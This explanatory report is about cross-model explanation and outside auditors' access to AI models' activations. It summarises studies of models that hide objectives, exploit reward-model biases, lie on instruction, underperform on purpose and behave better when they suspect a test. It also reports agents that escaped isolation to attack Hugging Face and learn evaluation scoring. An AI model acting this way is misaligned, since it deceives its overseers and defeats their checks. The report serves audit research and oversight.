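# Cross-model explanation as a security tool between AI developers and auditors

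## What is cross-model explanation, and what problem would it solve?

Cross-model explanation uses one language model to describe in words what a different language model is computing. It is a method in AI interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and so far researchers have tried it on models that anyone can download. It matters for AI governance because an outside auditor judging whether a company's model is safe would like to look inside it, while the company does not want the model, or the secrets of how it was built, to leave its control. If the company released only some of the numbers the model computes along the way, and the auditor's own model could turn them into readable text, each side might get most of what it wants.

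Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, makes the auditors' case in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). It argues that a model able to recognise a test may behave well only during the test, so evaluators need to see its internal states as well as its answers. According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, third-party evaluations have mostly tested models through external interfaces. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains the developers' concern that some safety-relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The nonprofit evaluator METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was withholding information that could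 speed up other developers. The redactions limited what METR could publish rather than what it could see, but they suggest how much a developer thinks it could lose from disclosure.

Apollo holds that deep access is compatible with protecting intellectual property and security if someone builds the infrastructure for it, such as isolated evaluation environments. Cross-model explanation is another candidate. Understanding what it would and would not protect requires knowing the parts of a model.

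### Weights, activations and explainers

A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers it learned in training. They stay fixed once training ends, and whoever copies them has the model. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that recurs throughout this research, has about eight billion of them. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes through a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a running list of numbers, a vector, which every layer reads and adds to. Researchers call this the residual stream. If $h_{\ell,t}$ stands for the vector at token $t$ after layer $\ell$, then

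$$h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + u_\ell(h_{\ell-1,1}, \dots, h_{\ell-1,t}),$$

where $u_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ works out from that token and the ones before it. The numbers that arise in this way for a particular input are the model's activations.

The unfinished sentence "Paris is the capital of" is five tokens long. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and produces a residual-stream vector of 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer, so it computes 160 vectors, or about 655,000 numbers, before it predicts the next word. Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" changes these activations but not the model's eight billion weights. This difference makes the idea attractive for security, because someone with the 160 vectors has only the record of one short run, while someone with the weights can run the model on any input for as long as they like.

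Nobody can read such a record unaided. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that detects a single property, such as lying, from activations. They can also use an explainer, a language model that takes in activations and produces text about them. The terms "target", for the model under study, and "explainer", for the model that describes it, come from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic gives a simple example in its account of activation oracles, which are explainers that answer free-form questions. Researchers trained a target to play a version of Taboo in which it gives hints about a secret word without stating it. They then fed the target's activations to the oracle and asked, "What is the secret word?"

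The word "explanation" overstates what this method provides. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), the work closest to what an auditor would need, says its output should be treated as a readout of a representation rather than a causal account. An explainer may correctly find that a vector contains a person's profession even if the target did not use that fact in its answer.

In self-explanation, the explainer starts as a copy of the target. "Self" is a loose term, as Li and colleagues concede, because training changes the copy while the target stays fixed. In cross-model explanation, the explainer comes from a different model. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* calls these two cases self-decoding and cross-decoding, with the target as the "donor" and the explainer as the "decoder".

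Auditors also classify their access by how much of the model they can see. With black-box access, they can only send queries and observe outputs; *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Grey-box access adds information such as token probabilities or the model's written reasoning, which METR (2026) received when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. White-box access extends to internals such as activations and gradients (which record how a small change in each internal number would alter the result). It doesn't require possession of the weights, because a developer can let an auditor see or query internals through an interface or at a supervised site, which the governance literature calls structured access.

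### The trouble with copies

The best-known explainers are self-explainers. An activation oracle typically starts as a copy of its target, and so do both halves of a natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed this method at Anthropic and describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One half turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, which lets the researchers score the description. The first half has the target's full architecture, while the second keeps only the layers up to the one under study, which is usually past the middle.

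This is no difficulty for a developer looking after its own model, but it defeats the purpose when the developer is asked to equip an outsider. An auditor who received both halves would hold one full-size altered copy of the secret model and a large part of another. How much of the original a thief could recover from an altered copy would depend on the training, and in one common set-up the thief could recover all of it. Li and colleagues trained some of their explainers with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small add-on beside them. On descriptions of internal features, a LoRA copy of Llama-3.1-8B explained the original as well as a fully retrained copy did, with scores of 76.0 and 76.2 out of 100. Removing the add-on from such a copy leaves the target itself. Sending only the add-on would not help either, since it does nothing without the model it was made for.

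Fraser-Taliente and colleagues publicly released trained autoencoders for popular open models. Anyone can already download those models, so a copy gives away nothing new.

A developer could instead keep the copy in-house, run it for the auditor and send back only the text. This would keep the weights safe, but the auditor would be relying on the developer's own tool for information about the developer's model.

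An explainer built from some other model, such as an open one the auditor downloaded, contains none of the developer's weights. The auditor can own it, inspect it and run it anywhere. But it has to learn to interpret another model's activations. When two models are trained separately, the seventeenth number in one model's vector has no particular relation to the seventeenth in the other's, and the vectors may not even have the same length. Llama-3.1-70B's vectors have 8,192 numbers, for example, while the 8B model's have 4,096. So researchers put a converter between the two models, either a learned linear map, as Li and colleagues did, or a small trained network called an adapter, as in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*. Li and colleagues found that even with a converter, other models, including a much larger one, generally explained a target less well than its own copies and close variants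 did. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports only a moderate gap.

The converter also has a drawback for security, because it has to learn from a large number of the target's activations. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* used 469,000 training samples in a first stage and 950,000 question-and-answer pairs in a second, and every layer of every target needed its own adapter. The researchers could train from stored activations without keeping the target loaded, which suggests that an auditor could do the same without access to the weights. But the developer would then have to release a large stock of activations before the audit began, or train the converter and ask the auditor to trust it.

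### An imagined audit

Suppose this preparation is done, and an auditor runs a coding test in which a model could delete files it was told to leave alone. The developer's model leaves them alone, and the auditor wants to know whether it would have done so if there had been no sign of a test.

The auditor starts by sending test prompts and some ordinary coding requests for comparison. A developer that can identify the auditor's prompts could prepare the model for them, and an auditor may be reluctant to reveal a test it hopes to reuse.

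The developer then runs the prompts and records the activations. The auditor isn't present, so they have to trust that the developer used the model it sells and that the activations came from these prompts. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) simulates this kind of fraud in one of its case studies, where a developer answers a query to a classifier with the classifier's response to a different input. The auditor trains a probe on the hidden layers to detect the switch, using between one and 1,400 queries per model. This setting is much simpler than a frontier language model, but the same concern applies.

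In the third step, the developer releases activations from one agreed layer. Even one layer would yield 100,000 vectors from two hundred prompts of five hundred tokens each. Each vector evidently carries a good deal of its input, because an adapter in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* first learns to reconstruct the text that came before a token from that token's activation. The auditor wrote the prompts and learns nothing from recovering them, but many developers place their own instructions ahead of the user's text, and the vectors would presumably contain traces of those too. The developer and auditor also need to negotiate which layer to use. In tests on one small model, *Universal Activation Verbalizer* got its best readings from the middle-to-late layers, so a developer that offered only an early layer would be giving the auditor less useful data than it seemed.

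The auditor's explainer then describes the vectors. Suppose it reports something like "an artificial scenario set up to see what the assistant does" at several points in the coding test and nowhere in the ordinary requests. The auditor has to ask whether that is true, and of which model. In its discussion of activation oracles, Anthropic warns that an answer may reflect the oracle's understanding more than the target's. An explainer that can infer from the recovered text that the task looks staged might describe it that way even if the target never represented it as staged.

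The last step is therefore to test the description, and the tests an auditor can run depend on its access. The easiest check needs only more prompts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the user being a Russian speaker. The researchers changed the word "vodka" in the message to "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian, which was evidence against that one word being the cause. Our auditor could likewise make the coding test look more like real work and check whether both the description and the behaviour changed.

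Stronger checks require more access from the developer. In the Russian case, the researchers later found malformed training data, which an outsider would not normally see. In another experiment, a description suggested that Opus 4.6 planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted the edit into a direction (a vector that represents a concept), and added it to the model's activations while it was running. The rhyme changed in about half the trials. To run this test, an auditor must be able to change the target model's activations as well as read them, and a developer that allows reading may well refuse to allow changes.

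### What exists and what is only proposed

Researchers have shown that one model can describe another's activations when both are open. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, one small explainer, Qwen3-4B, answered questions about activations from the Llama, Gemma and Yi families, using a separately trained adapter for each target. The inputs were at most 64 tokens long, and the questions were about the text's content, such as its gist or a person's profession. This is quite different from using a frontier model's activations to find out whether it is hiding something. The work aimed to make explainers that researchers can reuse across models and that cost less to train, rather than to improve security, and the paper mentions auditing only in passing.

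There is also good evidence that developers can use explainers on their own closed models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the company used the method in its pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. But those explainers were copies of the target models, and Anthropic's own staff used them.

The idea that an outside auditor could read a closed model's activations with an explainer made from a different model is an inference from these two lines of work and from auditors' demand for deeper access. As of early December 2026, no outside auditor appears to have published an audit of a closed frontier model using this method. Recent evaluations have relied on other evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied on access through an interface and on information that Anthropic supplied.

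The nearest case is at OpenAI, which named four outside assessors in November 2026. Researchers from one of them, the interpretability firm Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that make OpenAI's own researchers the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings as the work proceeds. He thinks this looks much like contract work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure on-site environment, so the assessors can work at OpenAI without the models' activations leaving the company.

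## What can an auditor learn from a model's internals that its outputs do not show?

Handing over activations has drawbacks for a developer, so an auditor who asks for them should be able to say what they would reveal that ordinary testing would not. For years, people argued mostly on principle about whether auditors need this access. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) took one side, while others held that the access an auditor needs depends on the question. Recent experiments have measured the difference, and the results so far support the second view. Internals can add a good deal if a model, or its developer, is able to give a normal-looking answer that hides the problem, but they add little if the problem already shows in the outputs.

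### Trading access against data and compute

Goyal, Cen and Ho ran the broadest of these experiments in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published in November 2026. They describe an auditor's resources with three numbers: $\ell$, how far into the model the auditor can see; $n$, how many queries the auditor can make; and $p$, how many parameters the auditor's probe has. At the lowest level of access, the auditor sees only the model's answer. Higher levels add the model's confidence in that answer, then the last hidden layer, and so on back towards the input. For each combination of resources, the researchers trained many probes and recorded the best result, $P(\ell, n, p)$. If two combinations reach the same $P$, an auditor can trade one resource for another. $P$ is a lower bound on what those resources could achieve, because someone might design a better probe.

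They applied this to three tasks. One was to estimate how unfairly a classifier treats two groups, measured as the gap between its average predictions for them:

$$\Delta = \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid a=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid a=0]\,\bigr|,$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for a person $x$ and $a$ marks the person's group. Across 1,650 small classifiers, seeing the internals cut the average error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and so did more queries, by 0.04 to 0.10, once the probe was reasonably large. This is unsurprising, because the gap is a fact about outputs and the auditor's only difficulty is seeing enough of them.

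Internals helped much more in catching a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers made the swap hard to spot by choosing the most similar input that the model classified the other way with about the same confidence. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Probes that saw only the final answer stayed at 0.50 however many queries or parameters they had. A bare "yes" is a plausible answer to many inputs, so a probe would have had to learn the whole target model to tell that it was not the model's real answer to this one. Averaged over the data and probe sizes, the model's confidence score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Goyal,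 Cen and Ho suggest that the first layer helps because it still holds details of the input that later layers drop. These gains bring the average only to about 0.69, and they depend on the activations being genuine.

The remaining task comes closest to a real safety audit. It involves detecting lies by four open language models, Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, using labelled transcripts from the public dataset Liars' Bench. A user asks whether a statement is true, and a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's text) tells the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

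Giving the probe access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, probes reached 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts. With one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, they reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

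These scores fell sharply when the researchers tested the same probes on other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knows something because the user has stated a harmful purpose. Average AUROC with all the data and every layer dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. The Llama and Mistral probes did no better than guessing when a model under pressure picked a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. More training data usually made the transfer slightly worse, and access to hidden layers did too for these lies under pressure.

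Goyal, Cen and Ho's explanation is that a probe may have learned to detect an instruction to lie rather than lying itself, because the system prompt was in the target's context when it computed its activations. The Llama results fit this explanation, since scores fell least for a kind of lie whose system prompts can also ask for deception. A model that deceives without being told to has no such instruction for a probe to detect, so the 0.13 gained from one layer may well overstate what an auditor would gain in practice.

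### Searching for a hidden objective

A probe can find only what somebody trained it to find, but an auditor often doesn't know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. Researchers study this harder problem with auditing games, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and others try to find it. They call the flawed model a model organism.

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of four human teams found the hidden objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho note that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to an ordinary query interface did not.

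This comparison changes access to both the model's internals and its training data, and the training data alone can reveal an objective, so the advantage may not come from the internals. Later work with AI agents in place of human auditors shows the same problem. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent won the game 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine over the training data were both key to winning. The main interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into features from a learned dictionary. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the autoencoder helped only if its own training data included the documents that planted the objective. They suspect that it may have worked largely as an indirect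 way of searching those documents.

Their 2026 experiment tried to separate the two. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had read a set of invented documents about a fictional Oxford study listing 52 biases of reward models, from a liking for chocolate in recipes to a dislike of sending users to the doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and hide the reason. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated, with different combinations of tools. It won if its report established that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon; listing odd behaviours wasn't enough. The agent's natural language autoencoders had trained only on general text, without the invented documents. The results depended on what else the agent could search:

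| Training data the agent could search | With natural language autoencoders | With sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| None | Won 12–15% of the time, against under 3% without them | No reliable gain |
| Early training data only, including the invented documents | No gain, since search alone did well | No reliable gain |
| All training data | Won more often than without them | No reliable gain |

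The figures in the top row come from Anthropic's summary of the work. In a typical successful audit with no training data, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the autoencoder over the response, and read descriptions that connected the chocolate to known reward-model biases. The agent could have seen the chocolate from the output alone, but it learned the reason from the activations. The autoencoders did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

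With a success rate of 12–15%, most investigations failed, although an auditor could run many. The grading also somewhat favoured evidence from internals, because the researchers added a clause crediting such evidence after judging that an earlier rubric undervalued it. A more serious concern for cross-model explanation is that the autoencoder began as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained what the target had learned from the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the autoencoder's training drew out this latent knowledge. An auditor's explainer, built from a different model, would not have been trained on documents about the Oxford study. It might identify the concepts of chocolate and scoring in the target but miss the idea that connects them.

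### Models that suspect a test

The argument for internals that carries most weight with evaluators concerns models that can tell when somebody is testing them. Suppose a model misbehaves at a low rate $a$ when it suspects a test and at a higher rate $b$ when it doesn't, and that it suspects one in a share $s$ of test runs. The auditor then measures

$$s\,a + (1-s)\,b,$$

whereas the figure that matters for real use, where suspicion is rarer, is closer to $b$. With $a$ at 2%, $b$ at 10% and $s$ at one half, the test would give 6%. Running more tests of the same kind makes this figure more precise but no closer to 10%. The auditor needs a way to tell which runs aroused suspicion, or to remove the suspicion.

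Apollo Research made this case in May 2026, using evidence from its earlier work with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers removed passages about being evaluated from the model's written reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. So suspecting a test changes the model's behaviour. The experiment required reading and editing the model's written reasoning, but it did not involve activations. The case for reading activations depends on a further claim, that models may suspect a test without writing it down. Apollo cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, in which tools that read activations found unwritten suspicion at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for suspicion stated in the reasoning. Apollo also argues that training can remove such thoughts from a model's text more easily than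 from its activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the most detailed measurements, on Claude Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description of the activation at each one, and counted the transcript as showing awareness of being tested if even one description referred to a test. The rate was above 5% on ten of sixteen evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its text. According to Anthropic, the rate was 16% on a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark, but less than 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share for training.

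Nobody can check these figures against what the model actually believed, so the researchers tested whether the figures rose and fell when they should. Adding a direction for evaluation awareness to the model's activations raised the measured rate on all six evaluations tested, and subtracting it lowered the rate. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary use, the rate fell or stayed the same on every one, though some differences were within noise. The steering result is more persuasive because the prompts stayed the same, so the change could not have come from how much they looked like a test.

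The researchers advise using the rate only for comparisons, because the choice of 50 tokens was arbitrary and a rate of 20% does not mean that the model thought it was in a test a fifth of the time. In a blackmail scenario, the autoencoder found awareness of being tested less often than the model stated it outright, partly because the sampled tokens missed the relevant passage. More worryingly, even the tokens right beside a written statement of suspicion produced descriptions that didn't mention it. An auditor therefore could not treat a lack of suspicion in the descriptions as proof that the model suspected nothing.

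It is also less clear for Opus 4.6 than for o3 how much suspecting a test affects the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 has a section on suppressing the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Anthropic reports that this suppression modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially going along with harmful system prompts and misuse, and had limited effects on other evaluations. The company adds that noticing a test-like situation may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would help in real use too.

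Evaluation awareness is already a practical problem for outside evaluators. Apollo could not produce meaningful results on Opus 4.6 because the model was too aware of being evaluated, according to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's report on the same model's sabotage risk, recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness. Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test is easier than reading its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work, but note that the question prompts the model to look for clues it hadn't noticed at the time, and that the answer is unreliable if the model is deceptive.

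### Audits that needed only queries

Some of the clearest successes in auditing have not involved internals. In November 2026 Liu and Yang, at Tianjin Medical University, published two studies in which a language model, GPT-6 Astra, audited small models that predict medical outcomes. In one, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), they trained networks of up to 38,401 weights on simulated patients with brain haemorrhage and planted a relationship in some of them. Astra had a tool for running calculations, with access to either the network's weights or only a function that returned its predictions. It recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs and did equally well without the weights. In all six attempts, three of them with predictions only, it also found that one network understated the risk for women farmers over 65.

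*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) used records from a real stroke trial. The researchers planted one flaw in each of 24 models, mixed these with eight clean ones, and had Astra audit each model three times through queries alone. Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models. It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that could be checked, 60% failed a test fixed in advance. Most of the failures described real but small features of the model, but 15% of the checkable reports matched nothing the researchers could find in it.

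Auditors should be cautious about applying these results to language models. The stroke models take 25 clinical variables and return an exact risk score, so an auditor can change one input at a time and watch the effect. A language model takes any text and returns more text. Llama-3.1-8B also has about 200,000 times as many weights as the largest of the simulated networks. Liu and Yang's prompt for the stroke audits named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a script written with those kinds in mind found all 24 flaws. Their comparison was also with access to weights, not to activations read by an explainer. Most importantly, a stroke model cannot detect an audit and gives the same answer to an auditor as to a doctor, so the main reason for distrusting a language model's outputs, that it may behave differently when audited, does not apply.

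*AuditBench* is stronger evidence because it tests language models that hide their behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or opposition to regulating AI, and used further training to remove most of their confessions. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then tried to identify each behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which did not use the models' internals. With that tool, a second model wrote many varied opening texts, and the target continued them as plain text, outside its usual chat format, where it was more likely to reveal something about its behaviour.

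Tools that used the internals did less well. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but on those with the strongest training against confession, the rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower than with chat alone. Activation oracles were among the better of these tools. In the easiest group, they raised the agent's successes on models that opposed AI regulation from 1 to 14 out of 16 attempts, but two of the query-based tools reached 15.

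The agent was part of the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often ignored useful tools, followed false leads or failed to understand the evidence, so a more capable auditor might learn more from the same activations. The query-based tools also need more access than a customer normally has, because making a model continue raw text or write the user's next message requires control over the prompt format, which a developer may not offer. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

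Queries probably work well in these games because the models often reveal the reasons for their behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted biases about race, gender or age in clinical decisions. The more often a model mentioned its bias in its written reasoning, the more often query-only audits succeeded, with a correlation of 0.79. *Pando* (2026) found that when models explain themselves faithfully, prompting matches or beats every method that uses their internals. It also warns that a tool using internals can appear to work only because it gets the model to reveal something that good questions would also have revealed. These results suggest that query-based audits would be weakest against a model that does not disclose its reasons. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that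 deliberately underperformed. All of this evidence comes from planted behaviour, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether tools that help to find planted flaws also help to find ones that arise naturally.

### How many layers to ask for

An auditor who needs a model's internals may not need many of them. In the lie-detection experiments, one layer provided nearly all the benefit, and a developer would much rather release one layer than thirty or eighty. For an auditor trying to detect a known kind of lie, requesting a single late layer seems a reasonable place to start.

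But the right layer depends on the task. Catching a substituted response also required the layer nearest the input. In the hidden-objective game, autoencoders that read a layer just before the middle of the model detected its knowledge of reward-model biases, while those that read a layer two-thirds of the way through revealed particular biases but never the idea behind them. The researchers knew where to look because earlier work had located that idea in the same model. An auditor facing an unfamiliar closed model would have no such guide, and might do better to negotiate for a choice of layers and narrow it down after a trial than to agree on one layer in advance.

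The right amount of access also varies from model to model. With only the text of the replies, Goyal, Cen and Ho's probes scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral, the only model for which deeper layers kept helping. They warn that an access rule tuned on one model may be wrong for another. If a developer refuses to release any layers, the auditor can ask for more queries. Without hidden layers, going from 100 transcripts to 3,000 raised the average score by about 0.17, and on Mistral, which gained the most from internal access, the extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

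## What access do outside auditors have today?

Most outside auditors see little more than what a model writes. During 2026 a few also got desks at the companies, interviews with staff and confidential documents, but this is different from access to a model's activations. Of the arrangements companies have announced, only Goodfire's work at OpenAI clearly involves a model's internals. Lawmakers have so far largely let developers decide what access to give.

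### Access by degrees

In 2022 Toby Shevlane proposed structured access, in which outsiders use a model through a controlled interface. This is a middle course between shutting them out and publishing the model's weights, which leaves more scope for misuse. In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined what researchers would need from such an interface. They classified the kinds of access a developer could offer, checked which kinds earlier research had used most, and interviewed AI researchers. They found that lack of access often held research back, but that needs varied greatly between research areas. They recommended a "research API", an interface built for outside study of proprietary models, and argued for giving researchers the least access sufficient for their work.

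Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, give a more detailed account of access for evaluators who test whether a model could help cause serious harm. They divide access into how much of the model evaluators can use, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. They then combine these into three levels, each including everything in the level before it.

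| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Queries, written reasoning, versions from different points in training, versions without training to refuse, the option to switch off safety filters | Adds further training on the evaluator's own data, token probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, the filters' responses | Adds activations and gradients, the ability to change internal states, further training towards a goal the evaluator defines, full access to the filters |
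| Information | System prompt, topics included in and excluded from training, the company's statements about its own tests | Adds a detailed description of how the company ran those tests | Adds a breakdown of the training data and the full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, releases that depend on the evaluation, or cases where privacy tools can protect the model |

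It is unclear which of these levels covers an auditor who wants to read activations without changing them. In their general classification, Charnock and colleagues count limited viewing of activations as grey-box access, the category on which Level 2 is based. But they list activations only under Level 3, together with gradients and the power to alter the model's internal states. This matters for cross-model explanation because they think developers could offer Level 2 today, while they describe Level 3 as experimental. An auditor who needed one layer's activations for an explainer would be asking for far less than Level 3, and could reasonably propose adding them to Level 2.

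Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that, as far as they could tell, outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on any closed model. They relied on public information and acknowledge that companies may have given undisclosed access. The access they could document was often short as well as shallow. For example, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. An auditor who first had to train a converter for a new model's activations would have little of that week left for the audit.

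Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company worried about disclosing documents could offer deeper access to the model instead, but they doubt that one kind of access can fully make up for another. They expect backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, to be very hard to find through queries, even for an evaluator with the full training dataset. The experiment with the fictional Oxford study suggests that some hidden flaws are easier to find with such access. But searching the training documents worked there because they spelled out the objective, and an auditor can't count on a developer's training data to do the same.

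### How far to trust the result

An auditor can have extensive access and still depend on what the company tells them. *Frontier AI Auditing*, also published in January 2026, therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels that rate how much confidence readers should place in an audit's conclusions. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. An audit at the highest level, AAL-4, could rule out significant deception by the company.

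The paper recommends AAL-1, which it equates with the best of current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. It sets AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors would see more non-public information and rely less on what the companies told them. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, but the paper recommends that the leading companies start pilots.

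These ratings would be demanding for an audit based on activations. Even an audit with activations from every layer would presumably rate low if the auditor could not confirm that they came from the deployed model. Whether the auditor can confirm this depends largely on where the model and the explainer run. The paper also suggests that AI could summarise or analyse information too sensitive for a company to share directly. An explainer that turned confidential activations into text would be one example, although the suggestion covers any sensitive information.

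### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's work in 2026 shows that access can grow quickly when a company wants it to. Much of the non-public evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerned Anthropic's February risk report, came from documents. METR had a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of the report that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public one.

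METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write before they answer. This was a considerable concession, because the models were internal and companies often hide or summarise such reasoning. Charnock and colleagues still class raw reasoning as black-box access. It is text the model produced, and the auditor has to decide how much to trust it.

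In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) followed within days. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them.

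Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on October 15, is the most developed example. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff have workspace and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Whether they can read activations therefore depends on whether those teams can. METR could use Anthropic's natural language autoencoders to do this, but it would then be relying on the company for the instrument as well as the model.

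METR's first published results from inside Anthropic rest on other kinds of evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. These sources suit METR's question of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but they would be much less useful to an auditor trying to learn whether a particular model behaves well only because it suspects a test.

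Of the three aspects of access that Charnock and colleagues describe, METR gained most in information and time. Its eleven weeks were well over twice the 20 business days they set as a minimum for their first two access levels. The change in its access to the models is harder to judge from the outside.

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire set a scope for each organisation. Goodfire's work on model internals goes beyond what Charnock and colleagues could find in January. It could show that outsiders can study a closed model's activations without a leak, but it could not show that an auditor could take the activations away and read them with a separate model.

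METR also investigated the July 2026 break-in in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how an evaluation was scored. This kind of investigation is much narrower than a stay inside a company because it is limited to establishing what happened in a known event. Activations might help to check a finding about motive, because agents may not write down all their reasons.

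### Who decides what the public can read

An embedded evaluator may see much that it cannot publish. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require redactions within categories fixed in advance. Anthropic also decides whether a passage fits one of them, EconoTimes reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI's four assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

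METR has kept the right to disclose that a company has redacted material and whether METR's own findings depended significantly on it. In its November report on Anthropic, METR used this right to include a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledges that it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they were meant to hide.

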